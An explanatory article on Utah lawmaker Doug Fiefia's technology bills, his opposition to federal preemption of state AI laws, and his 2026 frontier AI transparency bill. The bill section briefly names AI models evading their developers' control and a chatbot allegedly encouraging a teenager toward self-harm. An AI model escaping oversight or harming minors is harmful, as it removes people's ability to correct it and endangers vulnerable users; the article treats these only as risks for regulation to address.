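# Doug Fiefia: Utah's AI bills and the fight over federal preemption

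## From Google to the Utah House, and the Digital Choice Act

Doug Fiefia is a Republican politician from Herriman, Utah, a suburb southwest of Salt Lake City. He entered the Utah House of Representatives in 2025 and won a state Senate seat in November 2026, as Eric Cabrera reported in *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* (2026). His best-known bills regulate technology companies, first over social media data and then over artificial intelligence. The AI bills put him at odds with President Trump, a fellow Republican. The Trump administration wants one national AI standard and has pushed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Fiefia thinks states should keep writing their own rules.

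Fiefia came to politics from technology sales. He studied marketing and business administration at Utah State University, earned an MBA at Rice, and led sales teams at Google and the business software company Workday, according to *Representative Doug Fiefia (R-UT)*, a biography from Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers. Emma Pitts (2025), in *A Utah representative's bold move to rein in Big Tech*, put his time in the industry at nearly a decade. He started at Google as a salesperson and rose to manage a team that helped companies use an early Google AI model, Nicholas Riccardi (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*. Fiefia told Riccardi that what he saw there disturbed him, and that he concluded "Big Tech cares about their bottom line" and not about doing right by people. He still works in the industry, at a Utah cloud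 computing and AI company.

A year earlier he had told the story somewhat differently. In an interview for *He once worked for Big Tech* (Beal-Cvetko, 2025), he traced his unease, and eventually his departure, to how much personal data Google held and how the company used it. At first he saw the data as a way to connect products with people who were searching for them, but he came to think that users "were never the customer" and were instead the thing for sale. The two accounts are compatible, but both are a politician's recollections, one given after he had passed a data bill and the other while he campaigned on AI, and they are better evidence of his motives than of Google's conduct. Neither article identifies a particular product or decision that he objected to, and Google did not respond to Beal-Cvetko's request for comment.

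### Utah's legislature and its earlier AI law

Utah's lawmakers meet for one short general session a year, which in 2026 ran from January 20 to March 6 (Christina Jepson, *Let the Games Begin*). In that time, a bill has to get through committee and floor votes in both the House and the Senate. A legislator can offer a substitute, which replaces the bill's text but keeps its number. Lawmakers can also circle a bill, or put it on hold on the chamber floor, and a circled bill dies if nobody takes it up again before the session ends. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader moved to circle Fiefia's 2026 frontier AI bill, HB 286, and that it never received a final vote. A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A bill that becomes law takes effect 60 days after the session adjourns unless it names another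 date, according to the Utah Governor's Office.

Utah had regulated AI before Fiefia joined the House. A 2024 law, SB 149, required businesses to tell consumers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and required people in licensed occupations to disclose this without being asked. Lawmakers narrowed these duties in 2025. SB 149 also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the AI Learning Laboratory, a program in which companies can test products under agreements that temporarily relax rules or penalties. *Utah built a shield against AI harm* pointed Utah businesses to the program as a testing ground for local innovation. These measures applied to companies that use AI, not to those that build the models. In Pluribus News' *Q&A* in October 2025, Fiefia described the approach as regulating "the deployers versus the developers", because that was where Utah saw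 the AI race happening. HB 286, a few months later, would have put duties on developers.

### What the Digital Choice Act requires

Fiefia's first big bill, HB 418 of 2025, created the Utah Digital Choice Act. It was meant to help people who want to quit a social network but stay because their friends and old photographs are there. Beal-Cvetko wrote that Fiefia explained the idea to less technical colleagues by comparing it to phone numbers. Customers who change carriers can keep their number under rules that go back to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and he wanted social media users to be able to keep their posts and contacts in the same way.

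The final text, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025), covers any public website or app that mainly displays content from its account holders, lets them create profiles, connects them socially and lets them post things others can see. It excludes email, cloud storage and document-sharing services, as well as entities run by a religious organization that are exempt from property tax. It sets no minimum size, so a start-up network has the same duties as Facebook. It protects users located in Utah.

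For "personal data" the Act borrows the definition in Utah's 2022 consumer privacy law, roughly any information that one can link to an identifiable person, and adds the social graph, the data that records a person's connections and interactions on a service. The social graph takes in:

- the person's connections with other users
- whatever the person has posted
- the person's comments, reactions and shares on other people's posts
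- other users' responses to the person's posts
- the metadata attached to all of these

It leaves out anything that other users have marked private, including private messages.

A user has two ways to get this data out. First, the company must, on request, hand over a copy of the user's personal data, including the social graph, in a format that is portable "to the extent technically feasible" and usable "to the extent practicable", so that the user can take it elsewhere. Second, every covered company must build an interoperability interface that lets users share a common set of data between services they choose. With the user's permission, outside parties can also use it to fetch the user's posts and learn when there are new ones. Unlike the copy, which only captures the account on one day, the interface provides continuing access, and it is much harder to build.

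The gateway must use an open protocol, a public technical standard free of license fees and patent restrictions. The Act does not name one. Harvard's Ash Center listed three candidates: ActivityPub, which Mastodon and Facebook's Threads use; the AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses; and DSNP. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection may approve particular protocols. A company that adopts an approved protocol is legally presumed to offer access on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, though an opponent can try to rebut this.

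Nothing may pass through the gateway without the user's consent, and companies must give users a prominent, permanent place to grant it. Companies must "reasonably secure" the data they obtain through the gateway. They don't have to share their own inferences about a user, their algorithms or their ranking systems.

The Division of Consumer Protection enforces the act, and its director can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. The division can also ask a court for an injunction, damages for injured consumers, surrender of the money a company made by breaking the law, and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. These sums are tiny for a company like Meta unless each affected user counts as a separate violation, which the text leaves unclear. The act does not give users a right to sue.

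### One user's move

Suppose a woman in Provo wants to leave her social network for a smaller rival. Under the 2025 text, she can ask her current network for her data and get her posts and photographs, her list of connections, all her comments and reactions on other people's posts, the public replies to her own posts, and the dates and other metadata. She can then load the file into the new network if that network has built a tool to read it.

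If she doesn't want to leave Oldnet right away, she gives consent there and names Newnet as the destination. Oldnet must then make the agreed set of data available over an open protocol and send a notice whenever she posts something new. She can keep posting on Oldnet while the same posts appear on Newnet, and she can close the old account later or keep it.

Some of what she sees on Oldnet can't move with her. She can take a comment she wrote under a friend's wedding photograph, but not the photograph itself. Private messages that other people sent her also stay. Whether she can take her own half of those conversations is less clear, since the exclusion covers "another user's" private content. Oldnet also keeps whatever it has inferred about her tastes. She arrives at Newnet with a list of her friends' names, which is useful only if they have accounts there too or if the two services actually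 exchange posts. The comparison with phone numbers fails here, because a number works on the new carrier from the first day, since every carrier has to connect calls from every other.

### Votes, praise and objections

*Data Sharing Amendments*, FastDemocracy's tracking page for the bill, lists its introduction on February 5, 2025, its passage by the House on February 21 and its passage by the Senate on March 5. The House vote was 64 to 1. The House accepted the Senate's changes the day the Senate passed the bill, as House chief clerk Megan Allen (2025) notified the Senate, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on March 27. When asked for the biggest win of the session, Cox picked HB 418. At a ceremonial signing in April, he said he had never seen a first-year legislator carry a bigger bill, Beal-Cvetko reported. Project Liberty's *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America*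 quotes him as saying on another occasion that it might be "the most important thing we've done for a generation".

Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, worked on the bill with Cox, Fiefia and the Senate sponsor, Michael McKell. By its own account, the group supplied technical insight into how to carry out the bill's mandates. It also developed DSNP, one of the protocols on the Ash Center's list. The group's involvement does not make the law a bad one, and the Act favors no protocol by name, but Project Liberty's praise for it is not independent.

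Other supporters focused on competition. Pitts interviewed Paul Allen, a co-founder of Ancestry.com, whose company had built a family app on Facebook after Mark Zuckerberg invited outside developers. The app drew a million users in 29 days and eventually 120 million. Then Facebook removed tens of thousands of apps, and Allen's company lost $750,000 a month in revenue and laid off 40 people. Ravi Iyer, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, said that the big networks stay big, even though many people dislike them, because everyone else is there. He hoped that if users could move, companies would compete to be of value to them and not just for their attention.

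The main objection came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. On March 7, two days after the bill passed, CCIA (2025) asked Cox to veto it. CCIA argued that the gateway would be dangerous however carefully the consent clause was worded. More companies would hold copies of the same data, giving hackers more places to steal it from, and a hacker who got into the gateway might reach many users across several sites at once. Companies also differ in what they encrypt and how long they keep data, and CCIA warned that they would have to weaken their security to make data accessible to others. The only benefit it weighed against these risks was the time a person saves when filling in a new profile.

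That last step is weak because it leaves out the benefit the bill's backers wanted. They meant to give users a credible threat of leaving, not just to save them typing. The security objection is stronger. The Act tells companies and third parties to protect the data they receive in accordance with their own privacy notices and security practices, so it doesn't force everyone down to a common standard, as critics charge. But this also means that a user's data is only as safe as the least secure service the user agrees to send it to, and the separate duty to "reasonably secure" data applies to social media companies, not to the other third parties that can connect to them. Requiring consent helps only as far as people can judge the security of an app they have just discovered.

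McKell amended *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025) in the Senate so that the division would enforce the Act "within existing budget allocations". The division therefore gets no extra state money and has to police some of the largest companies in the world with its existing staff. Companies pay for their own gateways, though they may charge a reasonable fee to anyone whose requests exceed a reasonable threshold.

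Fiefia answered conservatives who disliked regulating business at all by arguing that a user's posts are the user's property. "I created this. I wrote that. I posted this," he told Beal-Cvetko. The argument works well for posts but less well for a list of friends or a friend's reply, where more than one person has a claim. The legislature had to revisit that problem a year later.

### The 2026 amendments and the attempted repeal

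HB 418 gave companies until July 1, 2026, to comply. Fiefia told the Deseret News (2025) that the delay would give developers time to update their platforms and suggest changes to lawmakers. The changes came in HB 408, which he introduced in the 2026 session, again with McKell as Senate sponsor. HB 408 nearly became an entirely different bill.

On the evening of March 3, Senator John D. Johnson proposed a second substitute for *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026). It still listed Fiefia as chief sponsor but would have repealed the whole Digital Choice Act as of May 6, 2026, before companies had to comply with any of it. Two days later, Senator Wayne A. Harper proposed a third substitute for *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which dropped the repeal and restored the amendments. The House passed the bill on March 6, the last day of the session, according to BillSponsor's *Utah House Bill 408*.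 The final text, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), keeps the Act but rewrites much of it.

| Subject | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one's data | No deadline in the Act | Within five business days |
| Amount of data shared | A common set | A common set, or a part the user selects |
| Other people's replies to one's posts | Part of the social graph unless private | No longer listed in the social graph |
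| Consent | From the user | Also from other users whose data is in that person's social graph |
| Sharing between services | "Synchronous" | Continuous and in real time, with protection for companies during good-faith outages |
| A company's internal interfaces | Rivals must get an equivalent version | No such duty |
| Incoming data | Protocol must let services "contribute to" and synchronize data | No company has to receive data |

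The consent rule addresses a privacy problem that the CCIA letter had not raised, which is that a person's social graph includes other people's data. It could also weaken the law. If the woman in Provo needs each friend's consent to transfer that friend's data, her contact list may reach Newnet with most of the names missing, and those contacts are what kept her on Oldnet. (Read literally, the Act gives this right only to friends in Utah, because it defines a user as someone located in the state.) The last row of the table matters at least as much. Under the 2026 text, Oldnet must let her posts out but does not have to let in her posts from Newnet, so friends who stay on Oldnet may never see them. Supporters liked to compare the law to email, but an email gets through whichever provider the recipient uses.

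On the better reading of the law, the Digital Choice Act has been in force in its original form since July 1, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that HB 408 moved the start date to July 1, 2027, and the bill does replace the 2026 date with 2027 at the head of most sections. But HB 408 itself takes effect only on July 1, 2027, so it cannot delay a law that began a year earlier. The state's official code, in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), lists the main sections of the 2025 text as effective July 1, 2026, and superseded July 1, 2027, followed by the new wording. It dates the section on enforcement and fines, which HB 408 left unchanged, from July 2026. The woman in Provo could ask Oldnet for her data today and should get her friends' public replies with it. If she waits until August 2027, she should get her copy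 within five business days, but Oldnet could leave the replies out.

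## Opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws, May to December 2025

On May 22, 2025, about two months after Cox signed the Digital Choice Act, the U.S. House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. The moratorium was about 450 words of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages that Trump wanted Congress to pass by July 4. Some members hadn't noticed it. Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote afterwards that she would have voted no if she had known about it.

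### What the moratorium would have done

The House text in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It defined an automated decision system as any process that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition covers a lot of ordinary software, possibly including the formulas insurers use.

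The House listed several exceptions:

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to clear away legal obstacles to AI, or to speed up permits, zoning and procurement for it
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes it or a general law imposes it equally on comparable technology
- fees and bonds that are reasonable, based on cost and no different for AI
- any provision that carries a criminal penalty

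The drafters joined the first three conditions with "and". Read literally, this exempts a law only if it meets all three, and few ordinary consumer protection laws are mainly meant to help AI. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* favored a more lenient reading, in which laws that treat AI like any other technology survive, but courts would have had to decide between the two readings.

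The freeze would have blocked Utah's SB 149 under either reading, because the law's disclosure duty applies only to AI and no exception covers it. Utah could not have fined a company for ignoring that duty. If a company's chatbot misled a customer about a price, the state could probably still have used its ordinary law on deceptive sales.

Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated preemption "likely" for SB 149 and "possible" for SB 194, a 2024 Utah law against autoplay, infinite scroll and similar features on minors' social media accounts. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that campaigned against the moratorium, but MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reached largely the same conclusion about both kinds of law. Haykel did not examine the Digital Choice Act, which seems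 less likely to be preempted because it does not regulate ranking algorithms.

On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, turned the House ban into a condition on federal money. The Senate could not simply copy the ban because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but keeps out provisions unrelated to the budget. Under the committee's version, states that wanted funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion effort to extend internet access, would have to pause their AI laws for ten years. The committee also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

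Later in June, Cruz renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and said it affected only $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah as her example. The federal government had set aside $317 million in broadband money for Utah, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that the new text would bar Utah from committing that money until it certified that it had paused its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new money. A legislature might turn down $10 million, an even share of the $500 million among 50 states, to keep its laws, but $317 million is much harder to turn down.

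### Fiefia's letter and the press conference

Fiefia wrote a letter against the moratorium to Utah's U.S. senators, Mike Lee and John Curtis. The Deseret News reported that House leadership and 62 state senators and representatives, well over half of the 104-member Legislature, sent it. Republicans and Democrats signed it, including House Speaker Mike Schultz and Senator Kirk Cullimore, the Republican behind most of Utah's AI laws. The letter is dated June 6, 2025, according to a host who read the date out on KSL NewsRadio's *Inside Sources* (2025). FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that it was released on Monday, June 9, while the Deseret News reported that lawmakers sent it on Tuesday, June 10.

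The signers wrote that they shared Congress's interest in innovation and competitiveness, but that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and halt work in places where officials, companies and researchers were cooperating on good rules. They wanted the provision removed entirely. Fiefia told KSL NewsRadio that Utah's members of Congress seemed to agree, and that they liked the long list of names because it gave them leverage.

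On June 26 he and seven other Republican state lawmakers spoke at a virtual press conference that ARI organized. KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws* quotes him as saying there that the moratorium "would freeze this kind of forward-thinking work", meaning the state's AI Learning Laboratory. He probably overstated the danger to the laboratory itself, since a program that relaxes rules for AI companies fits the moratorium's exception for laws that remove obstacles. But the laboratory would have had less to offer companies, because Utah would have had few enforceable AI rules to relax.

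### The arguments and the replies

Fiefia's most basic objection was about states' rights. "We will not give over our control," he told the Deseret News, because Washington thinks that is how to win the AI race. This is weaker as a legal argument than it sounds, because Congress has wide power over interstate commerce and valid federal law overrides state law. Opponents also had a narrower argument, which the law firm Morrison Foerster mentioned without endorsing. Under the "anti-commandeering" doctrine, Congress can regulate companies but can't order states how to govern, and a ban on state laws with no federal rules behind it looks rather like such an order. Fiefia did want Congress to act on AI, but he objected to a ban that put nothing in place of the laws it blocked. He told KSL NewsRadio that Congress should "build out frameworks instead of imposing freezes".

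He also called states "laboratories for innovation when it comes to policy". One state can try a rule, and others can copy it or avoid the mistake. The usual reply is that this creates a patchwork of different state rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that it was hard to see how his company could comply with 50 sets of regulations, Tuquero reported. Although state lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, they had adopted only about 75 measures by early June, many of them on narrow subjects such as elections or the government's own use of AI.

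Even so, the patchwork complaint is a good one against rules on how companies build models. A company can show a disclosure notice only to customers in Utah, but it can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for everyone. Cullimore made this distinction. He signed Fiefia's letter, but he told the Deseret News that he would accept a funding condition aimed only at "foundational regulations", meaning laws that restrict the kind of technology AI companies can develop. Utah had no such laws, so his compromise would not have affected anything the state had already passed, though it might well have covered the bill on frontier developers that Fiefia introduced the following winter.

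Fiefia also told FOX 13 News that consumers would get hurt because Congress can't act as quickly as states. Supporters of the moratorium thought acting quickly was the problem. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast", in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. His argument is less persuasive because the bill contained neither a federal standard nor a deadline for Congress to write one, so Congress could have let the whole decade pass without acting. But if Congress is as slow as Fiefia says, the national framework he wants may also be a long way off, and companies would have to follow differing state laws until then.

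He also argued that without rules, companies that use AI responsibly lose out to competitors that behave unethically. Nate Sanders of SchoolAI, a Lehi company that makes classroom chatbots, told FOX 13 News that Utah had struck a nice balance and that his firm had not felt overreach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce countered that a patchwork of state laws hits small businesses hardest because they can't afford to work through conflicting rules, and a group of start-ups called it a complete barrier to entry. Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, granted that preemption would spare small firms high compliance costs. Both effects are plausible, and which is bigger depends on the rule, since a short notice to customers costs little but an annual audit could put a start-up out of business. The supporters' statements that Cruz's committee collected contain no cost figures, and Fiefia gave no example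 of a responsible company that had lost business to an unethical competitor.

Fiefia was more ambivalent about China. He told KSL NewsRadio that the arms race was an "excuse" for the moratorium, then added that the concern was valid. He usually said the country could move fast and still wear a seat belt. Cruz warned that a 50-state patchwork would "drive AI development out of America" and make the country lose the race. Laws like Utah's are unlikely to do that, because a company that moved abroad would still have to follow them when it dealt with customers in Utah. The warning makes more sense for state laws that slow the training of new models, but Fiefia was not defending any such laws in June 2025.

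Finally, Fiefia objected to the length of the ban. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported that he called a decade "a lifetime in technology" at the press conference. This may be his best argument, because ChatGPT was then less than three years old and nobody could say what states would need to deal with in 2035. But it is not an argument against every pause. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a tech industry group, defended the provision as a "temporary pause" that would give Congress room to write national rules. Fiefia did not say whether he could accept a much shorter pause.

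### The Senate vote

The Senate never voted on a shorter moratorium by itself. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to cut the moratorium to five years, but Blackburn abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the provision, Axios (2025) reported. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so both of Utah's senators voted to remove it. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

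The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had collapsed. No one can say how much Fiefia's letter contributed, because by then 260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also protested, including Cox and Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown. The letter did show Lee and Curtis that voting against the moratorium would not put them at odds with their party in Utah.

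### The task force

On July 21, Future Caucus (2025) named Fiefia co-chair of a new National Task Force on State AI Policy, with Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont. The task force's 12 members, six from each party, come from 12 states. They hold hearings and private briefings with experts, advise other legislators on AI bills and share what has worked in their states. They planned to publish a bipartisan policy memo in early 2026.

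Fiefia presents the task force as an answer to the complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork. He told Pluribus News in October that the states were coming together to share best practices and use them across the country. This can help a little, since compliance is easier when legislators borrow each other's definitions. But the task force can't bind any legislature, and it has no member from California or Texas, two of the four states that then had AI rules for the private sector as a whole. Its chairs don't fully agree either. Priestley sometimes wants rules for developers, which Utah had not adopted, and said that her aim is often to help smaller innovators. Fiefia said "maybe, maybe not" about whether the group would make specific policy recommendations. In July 2026, Future Caucus' page for the *National Task Force on State AI Policy* still showed no memo.

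### The executive order of December 2025

In mid-November, House Republican leaders were considering reviving preemption by adding it to the annual defense policy bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on November 20 and that the White House appeared to put it on hold. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and the administration stopped waiting for Congress to act, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

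Trump signed a revised order on December 11. It has four main parts:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- **A list.** Within 90 days, the Commerce Department must publish a list of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy and refer them to the task force.
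- **Money.** The department is to withhold broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers must work with Congress on a national standard that preempts state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on court rulings and federal funding. Morrison Foerster doubted that the funding threat was lawful. Conditions on federal grants must relate to the program's purpose and can't coerce states, and agencies can't go beyond what Congress authorized. The Supreme Court once let Congress hold back 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but in 2012 it rejected a threat to states' entire Medicaid funding. A state could still decide that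 a lawsuit over its broadband money wasn't worth the trouble. The child safety exception limits the legislation that Trump asked for, but Morrison Foerster described no similar limit on the lawsuits or the funding threats.

Fiefia called Trump's order "an overreaching act that fundamentally disregards the Tenth Amendment", which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. He also objected that it threatened state funding "with no federal standard to replace it with" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*). He used nearly the same words in KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*. He seems to have said little in public about the defense bill or the leaked draft.

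In the same statement, he supported "a singular national framework" if Congress wrote it after full debate, and insisted that states must remain "laboratories of democracy". These positions are compatible if the federal law sets a minimum that states can add to, but not if it also sets a maximum, as the White House wanted. Fiefia did not say which he meant.

Other Utah Republicans responded more mildly. Cox called for an alternative "focused on human flourishing" and wrote that states must help protect children, but he did not attack the order directly. Cullimore told Cabrera that executive orders should not act as legislation, but that the exceptions had eased his concerns. He thought Trump had in mind California, Colorado and New York, which wanted to regulate the models themselves, and that Utah could keep regulating how businesses use AI with consumers. Fiefia's next AI bill went beyond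 regulating that use.

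## The AI Transparency Act and the White House memo, January to March 2026

HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, would have made the biggest AI developers publish safety plans, follow them, and tell the state when something went wrong. Fiefia unveiled it on January 19, 2026, the day before the session opened. It mostly let the companies decide what the plans contained. The White House opposed it anyway, and it died in the Utah House without a final vote.

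### What the bill would have required

A House committee recommended the bill's first substitute on January 27. That version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer adjusts how a model behaves. Most of the bill's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue the year before.

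The bill covers two kinds of risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of these ways:

- helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
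- evading the control of its developer or user

A child safety risk is the risk that a chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, including self-harm, or severe emotional distress. The term covers chatbots that have at least 1 million monthly users and that minors are likely to use.

A large frontier developer would have had to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks. The plan had to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. It also had to cover risks from models used only internally. A company with a popular chatbot would have needed a similar child protection plan. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model,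 the company had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It could redact trade secrets or anything that would endanger national security, but had to explain each redaction as far as it safely could.

The bill required companies to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. These included stolen model weights, a loss of control that injured someone, and serious harm to a child by a chatbot. If a "critical" incident put someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company had to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. "Critical" incidents did not include child safety incidents, so a company that found its chatbot urging a teenager toward suicide would have had 15 days to tell the state and no duty under the bill to call the police. Companies also had to send the office a summary every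 three months of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers or violations, a rule that also covered smaller frontier developers. A court could reinstate a fired whistleblower and award double back pay, damages and legal costs. But an employee who sued without a reasonable basis might have to pay the employer's costs.

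Much of this came from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which defends the bill, lists the features the two share: the $500 million revenue threshold, the catastrophic risk plan, the ban on misleading statements, the deadlines for reporting incidents, and a way to align the state's reporting rules with later federal ones. Utah's bill had broader whistleblower protections than SB 53 and added the child protection plan.

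Both texts also share a weakness, since letting the state fine a company for breaking its own plan gives the company a reason to write one that is hard to break. Even a clear plan needs someone to enforce it, and Model Republic argued that Google and OpenAI were already failing to follow their plans under the California law.

### One company, two models

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has two models. Granite took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is over the threshold. Pebble took a fifteenth as much and powers a chatbot with 5 million monthly users, many of them teenagers. Because the company trained Granite, it is a large frontier developer. It must not mislead the public about its risks and must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Its other duties depend on the model.

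| Duty | Granite | Pebble, in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to publish and follow | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
| Summary before release | Catastrophic risk assessments | Child safety assessments |
| Report within 15 days | Critical safety incidents | Child safety incidents |
| Alert within 24 hours | If a critical incident puts life at imminent risk | No |
| Quarterly report on internal use | Yes | No |

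Now suppose the company updates Pebble without publishing a child safety summary, waits 40 days to report that the chatbot encouraged a boy to hurt himself, and skips a quarterly report on Granite. It could be fined $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. The $7 million total is 0.35 percent of its revenue, so the company might worry more about bad publicity than the fine.

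Pebble caused two of these violations, but the bill would not have covered it if the company had never trained Granite. A rival with the same chatbot and the same teenage users but no giant model would have no duties under the bill. Andrew Wood of TechNet, a network of technology executives, raised this problem when he said that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with the technical problem of frontier model safety (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*). He thought the combination made parts of the bill unworkable. The example doesn't show that, since the company can tell which duties it has, but it does show that training compute is a poor way to decide which chatbots are dangerous to children.

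### How well the threshold has held up

Training compute may also be a poor way to pick out the most capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic had clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training. The Utah bill also counts those stages, so the two figures are comparable.

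Anthropic would probably still have been a large frontier developer, because one model over the threshold is enough and "most" suggests that some of its models were over it. It would have needed a public safety plan, and the child safety rules would have covered any Claude model in a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. But it could have released most of its 2026 models without publishing a catastrophic risk summary. The bill would not have applied at all to a developer that kept every model under the threshold.

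Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that a rule based only on 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Fiefia was using California's threshold and could hardly have known Anthropic's training figures in January. But his bill did not let the state office adjust the threshold, only recommend changes to legislators in annual reports that were to begin in November 2027.

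### From the launch to the last day of the session

Fiefia launched the bill with a poll. The press release, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill. They had actually supported a general rule that AI companies must have safeguards against the gravest dangers and against harm to children, which is hard to oppose. Public Opinion Strategies conducted the poll for Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two advocacy groups promoting the bill, the Deseret News reported. The same poll found that 61 percent opposed Trump's December order against state AI laws. That result is more interesting because the voters were in a Republican state and the order came from a Republican president.

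At the committee hearing on January 27, Fiefia told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Fiefia said that OpenAI had rushed to release the model Raine used because it wanted to keep up with a competitor. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reported that he later told the House the company had not followed its own safety protocols. Raine's family has sued OpenAI. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) presented the chatbot's role in his death as the family's claim, while Fiefia spoke of it as fact.

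HB 286 would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of its child safety assessments before a release, and Utah could have fined the company if it then ignored its own plan. The state could not have blocked a hurried release, but the requirement and the threat of a fine might have slowed one. That is far from showing that the bill would have saved Raine.

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for AI regulation, sat beside Fiefia at the hearing and told legislators that profit was the only principle guiding the technology's development. Asked whether the bill went too far, Fiefia said he had already removed a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety protocol standards. The committee backed the substitute 8 to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

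The bill got no further than the House floor. On February 5, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle it, which put it on hold. The dated list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled the bill a week before the White House sent its memo against it, although UPR reported that the memo came days before the bill was circled.

White House pressure may still have been the reason. Axios' *Scoop* reported that White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. Those talks began around the end of January, counting back from the memo. A source told Axios that the officials suggested no changes and that one of them said that nothing Fiefia could do would make him happy. None of these reports gives Snider's own reason for the motion.

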